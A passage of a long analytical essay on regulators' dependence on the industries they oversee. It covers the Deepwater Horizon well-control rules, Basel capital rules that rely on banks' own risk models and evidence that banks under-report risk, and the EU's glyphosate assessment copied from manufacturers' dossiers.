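While a crew drills, the well is full of mud, a heavy fluid whose weight holds back the oil and gas. Before the rig leaves, the crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater, so the cement at the bottom of the well has to hold back more of the pressure. The crew first checks the cement with a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If pressure builds up again or fluid flows out, something is leaking.

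No federal rule or written industry standard required this test or explained how to run it. BP planned one anyway but kept changing the procedure. *Negative Test Protocols*, compiled by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the successor to MMS on safety, lists at least six successive documents between 12 and 20 April. BP sent the last one at 3:36 p.m. on the day of the test. The version MMS had approved dated from 16 April.

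During the test, pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. Some experienced Transocean crew members attributed this to a "bladder effect" caused by the mud above. BP's site leaders accepted the theory, saw no flow from a smaller pipe, and counted the test as passed. The Oil Spill Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) calls the theory "facially implausible" and concludes that the test clearly showed a leak. A rule defining a failed test would have left less room for such explanations, though the crew might still have misapplied it.

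Before leaving a well, a crew sets a cement plug as a second barrier. MMS normally required the plug to be within 1,000 feet of the sea floor, but it could approve alternatives. BP asked to put the plug about 3,300 feet below it, which meant replacing much more mud with seawater before the plug was in place. An MMS official agreed in less than 90 minutes, according to the part of the Commission's report reprinted in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The Commission attributed the approval partly to a lack of training.

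Federal rules also covered the blowout preventer, which had blades, called blind shear rams, that were supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*, MMS had at one point halved how often preventers had to be tested because the industry argued that they were more reliable than the agency thought. But MMS had also adopted API's recommendation to take a preventer apart for inspection every three to five years. Transocean had not done so, because it preferred to service the device according to its condition.

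On 20 April the crew activated the blowout preventer only after oil and gas had passed it, and the rams never sealed the well. This was a failure to follow and enforce an industry standard that was already law. In testimony published as the Interior Department's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, an official said investigators had concluded that BP, Transocean and Halliburton all violated existing offshore safety regulations.

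MMS had trouble recruiting and training the staff who enforced its rules. The Oil Spill Commission found that the agency's salaries were too low to attract people with enough experience in deepwater drilling. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a government survey after the blowout thought their training was insufficient. Some relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting.

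### The safety-management rule that took 19 years

In 1991 MMS proposed to go beyond rules for particular pieces of equipment and require each operator to run a safety and environmental management programme, with written procedures, training and accident investigations. Some companies asked the agency to wait for a voluntary API standard on the same subject. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), MMS helped develop that standard, RP 75, and then asked operators to adopt it voluntarily. Annual surveys that MMS ran with API showed good progress, and MMS put off deciding whether to make the programme compulsory.

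In 2006 MMS published a study of 310 incidents that had killed 13 people and injured 97. Most involved failures in hazard analysis, management of change, mechanical integrity or operating procedures, all of which RP 75 covers. The agency concluded that requiring these four elements could improve safety. At a workshop in September 2009, the Offshore Operators Committee compared the proposed regulation to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and costly to recover from.

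API objected too, although the rule would have made parts of its own standard compulsory. A week after the blowout, Van Ryan (2010) wrote in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules* that API supported effective safety management but had feared the proposed regulations would undermine it. The Interior Department issued the rule in October 2010.

This episode comes closer than the rest of the case to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. MMS's own study is evidence of what the public interest required, and the industry worked openly against the rule for years. But MMS was still pursuing the rule in 2009 despite strong opposition, which a fully captured agency would not have done.

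The rule might not have prevented the blowout either. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had already adopted some modern safety practices in their company policies but had not applied them at Macondo. RP 75 was also a weak document to make compulsory, because it required operators to reduce only "unacceptable" risks and let them decide which risks those were. An official who thought a company was doing too little therefore had no grounds to intervene.

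### The operator's safety case

Britain changed its approach after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must now submit a safety case, a written argument that it has identified the major hazards of its installation and reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard requires the operator to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate, and its inspectors then check that the operator does what it promised.

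Norway tightened its system after the Alexander Kielland rig capsized in 1980. Like Britain, it sets goals and expects companies to show how they will meet them, but it does not use a safety case. Owners of mobile rigs instead need an "acknowledgement of compliance" from the regulator. In both countries industry standards serve as a benchmark of good practice, and officials can ask for more.

At Macondo, BP could leave a test procedure vague without breaking any rule about the test. Under a safety-case system, BP would have had to justify how it controlled the risk of a blowout, even without a rule on the test.

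A safety-case system demands more of the regulator than enforcing detailed rules does. The operator writes the safety case, so officials still depend on the company's information and have to notice what is missing. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP's risk matrix for Macondo covered more likely problems, such as a stuck pipe, but not a blowout. The engineers who wrote it might have omitted a blowout from a safety case too. The Board therefore argues that, to do more than check paperwork, the regulator must be independent, technically qualified, adequately funded and able to question a company's engineers vigorously.

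The Commission's main statistical evidence for the European approach is that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so the nature of the work is unlikely to explain the gap. But the safety case may not explain all of it, because Britain and Norway also give workers a formal role in safety decisions. The death rate also includes everyday accidents that have little to do with blowouts.

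Safety cases also have to cover the right things. In August 2009 the Montara well off Australia blew out and leaked for more than two months. Australia already required safety cases for offshore facilities, but a different authority oversaw wells.

### Dependence and the duty to raise revenue

MMS also collected the government's income from offshore oil. In a 2008 lease sale, companies bid a record $3.7 billion, including $34 million for the Macondo block. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the Commission's view that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe.

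The Commission linked this duty to how hard the agency would push for safety when doing so might slow leasing and production. It linked dependence on industry to weaknesses in the agency's rules and reviews, such as the missing requirements for cement and negative-pressure tests, the weak standards taken from API, and the official who was not trained to assess BP's request about the plug. The two problems were connected, because an agency that politicians valued for the revenue it raised had difficulty getting money for more engineers. The Commission also held industry, members of Congress and several administrations responsible for resisting or failing to support stronger regulation.

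The agency's most notorious scandal involved officials who handled oil sales and did not write drilling rules. In 2008 the Interior Department's Inspector General reported that these officials, whose programme took royalties in oil instead of cash, had accepted gifts from industry employees, and had socialised and used drugs with them.

After the blowout, the Interior Department separated revenue collection, leasing and safety, and BSEE took over safety in October 2011. The Commission had called an earlier version of the split a "significant improvement" but wanted an independent safety agency. The reorganisation removed the duty to raise revenue but did not supply the missing expertise, and the dependence on industry largely remained. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department still had difficulty hiring, retaining and training staff, and limited capacity to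 evaluate risk. Ten years after the spill, BSEE had about 770 people, and current and former employees and industry officials described it as an unhappy agency in E&E News' *'Broken' Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*.

### Industry standards since the blowout

There is still a good case for industry standards. The engineers who build blowout preventers know more than most officials about how the devices fail, and an industry committee can revise a document faster than an agency can change a regulation. Randall Luthi, who directed MMS from 2007 to 2009, rejected the Commission's claim of a systemic problem, pointing out in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel* that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident. The record on near misses is weaker, since the Commission counted 79 reported losses of well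 control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009.

Updating standards faster helps only if the regulator adopts the new editions. API published a fourth edition of RP 75 in 2019, but federal rules still incorporated the third edition, from 2004, according to BSEE's July 2025 agenda (BSEE, 2025), which included a planned update.

The government relied on API standards even when closing the gaps that Macondo had exposed. Rules issued in 2010 and 2012 required negative-pressure tests on wells with blowout preventers on the sea floor. They also adopted an API standard that defines the tests cement must pass before it counts as a barrier. The well-control rule of 2016 drew on API standards but went further on blowout preventers. The Project On Government Oversight's *Rollback* reports that when the Trump administration moved to revise the rule, industry groups asked officials to "eliminate any requirements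 that exceed API 53", the institute's standard for blowout preventers. By then BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule, according to the *Regulatory Tracker* of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

| Well-control rule | Main change | Interior Department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New requirements for blowout preventers and well control | Recommendations from the Deepwater Horizon investigations |
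| 2019 | Removed or relaxed some of the 2016 requirements | Fewer unnecessary burdens, with safety maintained |
| 2023 | Reversed or revised some of the 2019 changes | Operators' experience and data on incidents |
| 2026 (proposed) | Changes to reporting and recordkeeping | Clarification |

The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) presented that year's well control rule as smarter regulation. Under the next president, the department said the rule had "weakened certain safety provisions", according to Offshore magazine's *Interior Department finalizes new Well Control Rule*. This reversal looks more like a political choice than a result of dependence on industry. API's influence is clearer in the dispute itself, which was largely about how far federal rules should go beyond the industry's own standard.

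BSEE published the latest proposal, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), in February 2026 and invited tribal leaders to comment in a letter dated 9 March (BSEE, 2026). Reporting rules are especially important to a regulator in BSEE's position because they determine how much it learns about the industry's equipment before an accident.

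## Bank capital rules that run on the banks' own risk models

BSEE depends on oil companies for information about their equipment, but the rules are equally strict whatever a company reports. Banking supervisors went further in the late 2000s, when they began using many large banks' own estimates of how risky their loans are to calculate how much capital each bank must hold. A bank that reports less risk gets a lower requirement.

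Capital is mostly shareholders' money, including profits the bank has kept. When borrowers fail to repay, the losses reduce the bank's capital first, and depositors and other creditors lose money only once it runs out. Banks prefer to hold little capital because capital not needed for one loan can support another. Governments set a minimum because a failing bank also harms people who had no share in its profits.

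The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards become binding only when countries adopt them, agreed the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. Basel I, as the accord is known, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their "risk-weighted assets". Every ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan needed €8 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy.

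Basel II, agreed in June 2004, let banks replace these fixed weights with the "internal ratings-based" approach if their supervisor approved. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), every bank on this approach estimated how likely its borrowers were to default. Banks on the advanced version also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted.

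### The formula for a corporate loan

The committee wrote the formula and the banks supplied the main inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Who supplied it under Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD) | Average share of borrowers with the same rating who default within a year | The bank |
| Loss given default (LGD) | Share of the debt the bank loses if the borrower defaults during a downturn | The bank on the advanced version, otherwise the supervisor |
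| Exposure at default | Amount the borrower will owe when it defaults | The bank on the advanced version, otherwise partly set by the supervisor |
| Maturity (M) | Remaining term of the loan in years | The bank on the advanced version, otherwise usually fixed at 2.5 years |
| Correlation (R) | How closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | The committee's formula, which calculates it from PD |

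Capital as a share of the exposure, K, is then:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. For large companies, R is 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)), so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers towards 12% for the riskiest. The maturity adjustment is (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

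The N term converts the average default rate into the rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. Multiplying by LGD gives the bank's loss in such a year. The formula then subtracts the average yearly loss, PD × LGD, because the bank should already cover that through interest rates and provisions.

Suppose a bank lends to a large company, the loss given default (LGD) is 45%, and the bank estimates a probability of default (PD) of 1%. The correlation R is then 0.193, and the default rate in the very bad year is 14.0%. The loss is 45% of that, or 6.3% of the loan, and subtracting the average loss of 0.45% leaves capital of 5.9%. If the bank instead estimates a PD of 0.5%, the bad-year default rate is 9.8% and the capital falls to 4.2% of the loan.

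| Estimated PD | Default rate in the very bad year | Capital before maturity adjustment | Capital for a 2.5-year loan | Capital under Basel I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 8% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 5.9% | 7.4% | 8% |
| 5% | 28.4% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 8% |

With the maturity adjustment, cutting the estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% reduces the capital requirement by a quarter. The capital that supported €100 million of such loans would then support about €133 million.

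The committee chose the 99.9% confidence level partly because it knew that banks' estimates would contain errors. But this margin for error is the same for every bank, so it offers little protection against a bank that consistently errs in its own favour. The committee also relied on industry for some of the values it set itself. It estimated the correlations for household loans by working backwards from large banks' internal capital figures, together with supervisors' records of past losses.

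### Comparing the estimates with defaults

Germany adopted Basel II in 2007, and banks that chose internal models moved their loans over in stages, so for a time a bank could have some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used loan-level records from this period and concluded that banks systematically under-reported risk. In an earlier version, they put the gap between estimated and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The half-point difference in the worked example is at the low end of that range.

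The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also found that loans banks made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more, yet carried significantly lower risk weights.

Some of the gap could be due to the financial crisis, which began soon after the German reform. A PD is meant to be a long-run average, so defaults should exceed it in a recession. But the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests that they recognised risks they left out of their reported figures. Under-reporting was also greater at banks that stood to gain more from it, which a recession alone would not obviously explain.

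Banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans can be checked without waiting for defaults. Several banks lend to one borrower under a single agreement, so their estimates of its probability of default (PD) should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that within a syndicate the banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after they allowed for each bank's usual caution or optimism, so it does not merely reflect a few consistently optimistic banks being short of capital. It was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

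In their working paper, Plosser and Santos found differences in probability of default of up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio. A difference that large could improve a typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 ratio, its highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, by as much as 33%. This would raise a ratio of 9% to about 12% without the bank raising any capital, though the average effect would be smaller.

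Disagreement between banks does not by itself show bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined loans rated by more than one of nine large US banks. The banks' PDs differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Honest banks can disagree because they use different models or know different things about the borrower. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, treat credit models, private information and incentives as separate sources of disagreement in confidential Federal Reserve data. Plosser and Santos's result is better evidence of bias, because differences in models do not explain why banks with less capital would report lower estimates.

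### Under-reported trading risk

Banks report a "value-at-risk" for the bonds, shares and currencies they trade, which is a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In the period that researchers studied, the capital charge was this figure times a multiplier. The multiplier depended on the number of "exceptions", or days in the past year when losses exceeded the reported figure, according to slides by Begley and colleagues. It started at 3 and rose to 4 for a bank with ten or more exceptions.

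Suppose the true value-at-risk is €10 million and the bank reports €8 million. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the reported figure on about eight of the year's 250 trading days, instead of two or three. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, so the capital charge is 3.75 × €8 million, or €30 million, the same as for a bank that reports €10 million with a multiplier of 3. The higher multiplier cancels the gain from underreporting only after the exceptions have built up. Until then the bank holds a fifth less capital, which is most valuable to a bank that is already short of it.

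Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* that after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. In their first draft, from 2014, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many such exceptions.

Turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's equity and produce extra exceptions, even if the bank reports its risk honestly. Under-reporting was indeed especially frequent when the whole financial system was under strain. To distinguish this effect from deliberate under-reporting, the researchers used a threshold in the Basel rules at which the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The results supported the view that saving capital was a motive.

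### Why researchers could measure the bias

Several banks often lend to the same company, so an official who collects their estimates can see which bank's differ from the rest. The FAA had no second estimate to compare with Boeing's, because Boeing was the only company assessing the hazards of MCAS. Defaults are also common enough to count, while a regulator may see one deepwater blowout in decades. Governments already held the records. Plosser and Santos worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Firestone and Rezende at the Federal Reserve Board.

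However, supervisors need many years of default data, including a recession, to be confident that a bank's estimate is too low, and by then the bank may already have needed the extra capital. In a large group of companies with a true probability of default of 1% a year, the Basel formula's own assumptions imply that 0.5% or fewer default in about half of all years, because a few very bad years raise the average. A bank that reported 0.5% for this group would therefore look accurate or even cautious about half the time.

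The evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public interest is fairly clear, since the rules were supposed to match capital to risk, and the requirements moved away from it in the banks' favour. The link to banks' incentives suggests intent. But the studies do not show that supervisors wanted this result, and supervisors who accept a false figure have been misled, as the FAA was over MCAS. Supervisors may still have had reasons to be lenient, since Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point out in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* that national regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. They also report that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant.

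### The case for using banks' models

Basel I had serious faults too. According to Plosser and Santos, it won praise for harmonising national rules, but critics questioned the simplicity of its risk weights. A bank could charge a company with a 5% probability of default much more interest than one with a 0.5% probability, but needed 8% capital for both loans, so risky loans earned more on each euro of capital. Under the Basel II formula, the riskier loan needs 12.0% and the safer one 5.6%, if the bank estimates the probabilities honestly. Supporters of Basel II also expected banks to manage risk better once measuring it could lower their capital requirements.

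The studies address only part of this defence. In Germany, loans made under the model-based approach had higher default rates and lower capital requirements than the comparison loans, which is the opposite of what a risk-sensitive rule should produce. But the studies were not designed to test whether fixed weights lead banks to lend to riskier borrowers. Biased estimates can also preserve the ranking of borrowers. If a bank halved every PD, it would still have to hold more capital against its riskier loans than its safer ones, but its total capital requirement would be too low.

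Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability, and they later gave the example of the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, whatever their risk. Banks have little room to manipulate it, but it gives them an even stronger incentive to hold risky assets than Basel I did. It is therefore better suited to limiting the damage from bad models than to replacing risk weights.

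### What supervisors did about it

The first safeguard was that a supervisor had to approve a bank's rating system before the bank could use it, and the bank had to use the same ratings in its own lending decisions, so that a false rating would also mislead the bank. The higher interest rates on German model-based loans suggest that this safeguard was weak, because banks could charge for risks that their ratings missed. Approval also took a lot of work, even for supervisors with examiners resident in the largest banks. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed models at 65 banks, and the resulting decisions added about €275 billion to their risk-weighted assets.

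Supervisors also began benchmarking, in which banks estimate the risk of the same borrowers and officials look for outliers. In a 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical portfolio. If every bank had used the median risk estimate, most banks' capital ratios would have moved by less than one percentage point from a 10% benchmark, but a few would have moved by as much as two. The European Banking Authority now runs such exercises every year. Benchmarking can identify a bank that is more optimistic than its peers, but if all the banks are too optimistic, the median is wrong as well, and only actual losses can reveal the error.

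Stress tests reduce the dependence further. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to project how much each large US bank would lose in a severe recession, and the result helps determine the bank's capital requirement. The banks still supply the loan data but no longer choose the estimate. For years the Federal Reserve kept many details of its models confidential, partly to prevent banks from tailoring their portfolios to them. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment may expose mistakes in the models, but if it resembles the EPA's air-toxics rulemakings, most of it will come from the industry, and banks will know more about the test they have to pass.

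The remaining safeguard limits how far models can cut capital. Basel II set temporary floors at between 95% and 80% of an amount derived from the 1988 rules, depending on the year and the approach. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed a permanent "output floor". A bank's risk-weighted assets, as calculated by its own models, may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standardised approach, which uses fixed weights.

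The floor limits large understatements of risk more than small ones. Suppose a bank's only assets are €100 million of 2.5-year loans like the one in the example, and that the standardised weight is 100%. With a PD of 1%, the bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of €92 million. With a PD of 0.5%, it gives €70 million, which the floor raises to €72.5 million, so the bank keeps almost €20 million of the reduction. A real bank has many kinds of loan and the floor applies to the total, so cautious models for some loans can offset optimistic models for others.

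The Basel Committee also now sets a minimum probability of default of 0.05% for all borrowers except governments, and bars banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for some types of borrower.

### The rules in 2026

The EU, the UK and the US have diverged on how far to trust the banks' models.

| | Internal models for credit risk | Output floor | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
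| EU | Allowed, with tighter limits | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | In force since January 2025 |
| UK | Allowed, with tighter limits | Rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Start date set for January 2027 |
| US | Used by the largest banks alongside a standardised calculation | None in this form; the stricter calculation applies | Agencies propose to end the use of models for credit risk |

The EU's floor contains an exception that relies on the banks' own estimates. Many European companies have no rating from a credit agency, and their standardised weight would normally be 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may use 65% for such a company if the bank's own model gives it a PD of 0.5% or less. In the example, reporting a PD of 0.5% would reduce the model's result to €70 million and the floor to about €47 million, so the floor would have no effect. The EU has also twice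 postponed its new rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027, while it waited to see what other countries would do.

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), kept internal models but reduced the room for judgement. It proposed minimum values for probability of default, loss given default and exposure at default, and more detailed instructions for estimating them, so that risk-weighted assets would vary less between banks.

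The US already relied less on models, because its largest banks must calculate their requirements with both their own models and standard formulas, then comply with the stricter result. In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed a single calculation. The model-based method, known as the advanced approaches, would be removed, and a standard formula based on business volume would cover operational risk, such as fraud and system failures (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). Banks could still use their own models for trading risk, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) listed making robust models easier to use as one of the proposal's aims.

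Banks' judgement would still matter for corporate loans. Under the proposal, a loan to an "investment grade" company would have a weight of 65% instead of 100%, and the bank would use its own rating system to decide which companies qualify (Debevoise, 2026). The bank would have to use the same system in its business decisions and have it independently validated against outside information at least once a year. An abandoned 2023 proposal would have limited the lower weight to certain publicly listed companies. For borrowers near the boundary, a bank would gain more from an optimistic rating than in the worked example, since the rating would cut the requirement by 35%, from 8% of the loan to 5.2%. A slightly better rating for a clearly strong or clearly weak company would gain the bank nothing.

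A regulator can rely less on an industry's estimates and still become more lenient. The agencies estimate that the proposal, combined with changes to stress tests and to the surcharge on the largest banks, would lower core capital requirements by 4.8% for the nine bank holding companies that would have to use the new calculation. The 2023 version would have raised requirements by an estimated 16% for the bank holding companies it covered, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Both versions replaced banks' credit risk models with standard weights, so the reversal came from a decision about how strict to be. That decision followed what Debevoise describes as significant public backlash and internal dissent.

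The leverage ratio has weakened as a backstop too. When the agencies relaxed it in November 2025, the leverage requirement for the same nine companies fell from about equal to their risk-based requirement to about 77% of it. The Federal Reserve Board scheduled its vote on the final capital rules for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

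## Company studies and copied text in Europe's assessment of glyphosate

A cancer can take decades to appear and rarely has one identifiable cause, so pesticide regulators can seldom check risk estimates against outcomes, as bank supervisors can eventually check banks' own estimates by counting defaults. Pesticide regulators rely instead on animal experiments and on studies of people who work with the chemical. In the European Union, the company that wants to sell the pesticide pays for most of the experiments.

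Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, a weedkiller that the American company Monsanto introduced in the 1970s. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency and the EU authorities reached opposite conclusions about whether it causes cancer. Critics who then examined how the EU had reached its conclusion found that German officials had copied long passages of their assessment from the manufacturers' application.

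### How the EU approves a pesticide

The EU approves the active substance in a pesticide for a limited period, after which manufacturers must apply for renewal. For glyphosate, the applicant was the Glyphosate Task Force, a group of companies that included Monsanto.

The applicant first commissions a prescribed set of safety tests. The laboratories follow international test guidelines and work under Good Laboratory Practice, a system of certification and audits that began in the United States in the late 1970s after repeated testing fraud. The applicant must also search research published in the previous ten years. It then summarises all the studies, proposes a conclusion on each and submits everything as a dossier.

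One member state, called the rapporteur, checks the dossier and drafts an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) consults the public and experts from the other member states on the draft, asks the applicant for anything missing and publishes its own conclusion. The European Commission and the member states then decide whether to approve the substance.

Germany was the rapporteur for glyphosate. Its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health effects, and the German Environment Agency assessed published research on harm to the environment. BfR's *Glyphosate assessment* explains that under the legal procedure, these authorities do not run their own experiments.

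Europe's pesticide officials see the companies' work in detail. EFSA (2017) says that its experts rely mainly on the findings and raw data in the original study reports, and that it dismissed several company studies as deficient. It also raised a concern about short-term health effects that the applicants had not identified. The FAA, by contrast, never received Boeing's main hazard analyses of MCAS. Pesticide officials more often struggle with the volume of material. José Tarazona, the head of EFSA's pesticides unit, told the European Parliament that the company studies on glyphosate ran to several hundred thousand pages.

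### Opposite conclusions about cancer

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among people exposed to pesticides. Eight months later, EFSA's *Glyphosate* concluded that the chemical was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

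IARC and EFSA both assessed whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, meaning whether it can cause cancer at some dose. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies chemicals by hazard, also decided against calling it a carcinogen. The disagreement therefore cannot be explained by the common claim that IARC judges hazard while regulators judge risk, which also depends on how much of a substance people encounter. The EU does consider exposure, but it sets limits on it after the hazard assessment.

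The two sides differed more in what they examined and how they read it.

| | IARC | EU authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and the commercial mixtures that contain it | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Published research and publicly available government documents | Unpublished company studies as well as published research |
| Studies of people | Limited evidence of cancer | The German draft rated every study that reported a higher lymphoma risk as unreliable |
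| Studies of mice | Sufficient evidence, based on two company studies | Tumour increases in the same studies put down to chance |

The last row shows that access to confidential data does not fully explain the difference. IARC knew of the two company studies from public documents and drew the opposite conclusion from them.

### Comparing the assessment with the application

Several members of the European Parliament commissioned a systematic comparison of the German assessment with the companies' application from Stefan Weber, a plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the Austrian campaign group Global 2000, which opposes glyphosate. For *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (2019), they ran text-matching software on three parts of the 4,322-page assessment. They then read the matching passages and counted as plagiarism only those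 in which the authority presented the applicant's words as its own.

| Part of the assessment | Responsible authority | Share copied from the application | Share presented as the authority's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company studies on health | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Published studies on health | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Published studies on the environment | Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Summary and proposed decision | Several | 11.4% | Found almost only in the section on cancer |

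The highest share of copied text is the least troubling, because the BfR had announced that it would reproduce the companies' descriptions of their own studies. It added its comments in italics below each one.

It gave readers no such help with the published studies. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found plagiarism in eight subchapters, on DNA damage, cancer, reproduction, damage to the nervous system, further toxicity studies and three aspects of poisoning. About 94% of the subchapter on DNA damage came from the application. The application named the toxicologist Larry Kier as the author of that review, but the BfR left his name out. In the cancer subchapter, the BfR retitled a "Monsanto Review" by two named scientists "Additional comments".

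The BfR had also copied the applicant's ratings of how far to trust each study. These use a scale devised by Hans-Joachim Klimisch of the chemical company BASF, from 1 for "reliable without restriction" to 3 for "not reliable", with 4 for studies that cannot be rated. A study normally has to follow Good Laboratory Practice to score 1, so academic research rarely gets that score. All 58 ratings in the health volume matched the application in score and wording. The BfR took most of its explanation of how it had evaluated the literature from the companies' account of their own method.

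### Was the evaluation the authorities' own?

The BfR replied that assessment authorities everywhere adopt passages from an applicant's dossier after reviewing them critically. It said it had deleted many statements that were false or scientifically invalid, and saw no reason to rewrite those that were correct. In a second statement that year, EFSA (2017) said it was normal and necessary for parts of a dossier to appear in the draft. It added that more than 70 experts from public bodies had then reviewed that draft. When the question came up in the European Parliament, the BfR's president argued that the assessment was an administrative document, to which the rules for scientific publications did not apply.

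In 2018 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk checked 25 other EU pesticide assessments and found unattributed copying in 15. This supports the claim that the BfR followed common practice, but it does not show that the practice is harmless.

An official who checks a summary and agrees with it may leave it unchanged, so identical wording does not show whether anyone checked the content. But the officials' ratings matched the companies' on all 58 studies, which makes thorough checking less plausible. If an independent reviewer would have disagreed with the companies on one study in twenty, the chance of agreeing on all 58 would be about 5%. If the reviewer would have disagreed on one in ten, it would be 0.2%. The EU procedure did not force officials to copy, since the German Environment Agency, working on the same application, described its own method and gave each study its own score.

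Officials and specialists sometimes described the document wrongly. Germany's agriculture ministry told parliament in 2015 that the chapters on the scientific literature contained only assessments by BfR staff. Tarazona defended the report by pointing to the italic comments, but those followed company studies, and the accusation concerned published ones. He later said that the summary volume contained no copied text. The epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser accused the BfR of falsifying the contents of studies, apparently unaware that the companies had written the passages he was criticising.

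A 2009 cancer study in mice by the manufacturer Nufarm is the best test of the evaluation. The application reported no tumours related to the treatment. In the version of the evaluation that went to public consultation in April 2014, the BfR agreed in its own comment that there was no increase in malignant lymphoma. Yet the number of affected mice rose from 0 in the group given no glyphosate to 1, 2 and 5 in the groups given increasing doses. The BfR knew these figures, because it had discussed them in the summary volume of December 2013 and dismissed the increase as not statistically significant.

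Whether the increase is statistically significant depends on the test. If each group had 50 mice, chance alone would produce the difference between the highest dose and no dose about 5.6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. A trend test, which uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, gives about 1% for the same group sizes. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, the international guidelines recommended a test that the companies had not applied.

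The BfR recalculated the tumour statistics only after IARC had published its classification. It then found eight significant increases: malignant lymphoma in three mouse studies, kidney tumours in three and a cancer of the blood vessels in two. It had missed seven of them because it had relied on the statistics in the companies' study reports.

The BfR attributed all eight to chance, and its conclusion stayed the same. One reasonable argument for this is that an assessor who tests a hundred combinations of tumour, sex and study should expect up to five to look significant by accident. Chance is a weaker explanation for the repeated finding of lymphoma in three of five mouse studies, although untreated laboratory mice also develop lymphoma, at rates that vary between studies. Christopher Portier, an adviser to a campaign group, told the Commission's president in May 2017 that EU assessors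 had overlooked tumours. De Seze and de Bruijn (2017), writing for EFSA and ECHA, saw no need to revisit the evaluations.

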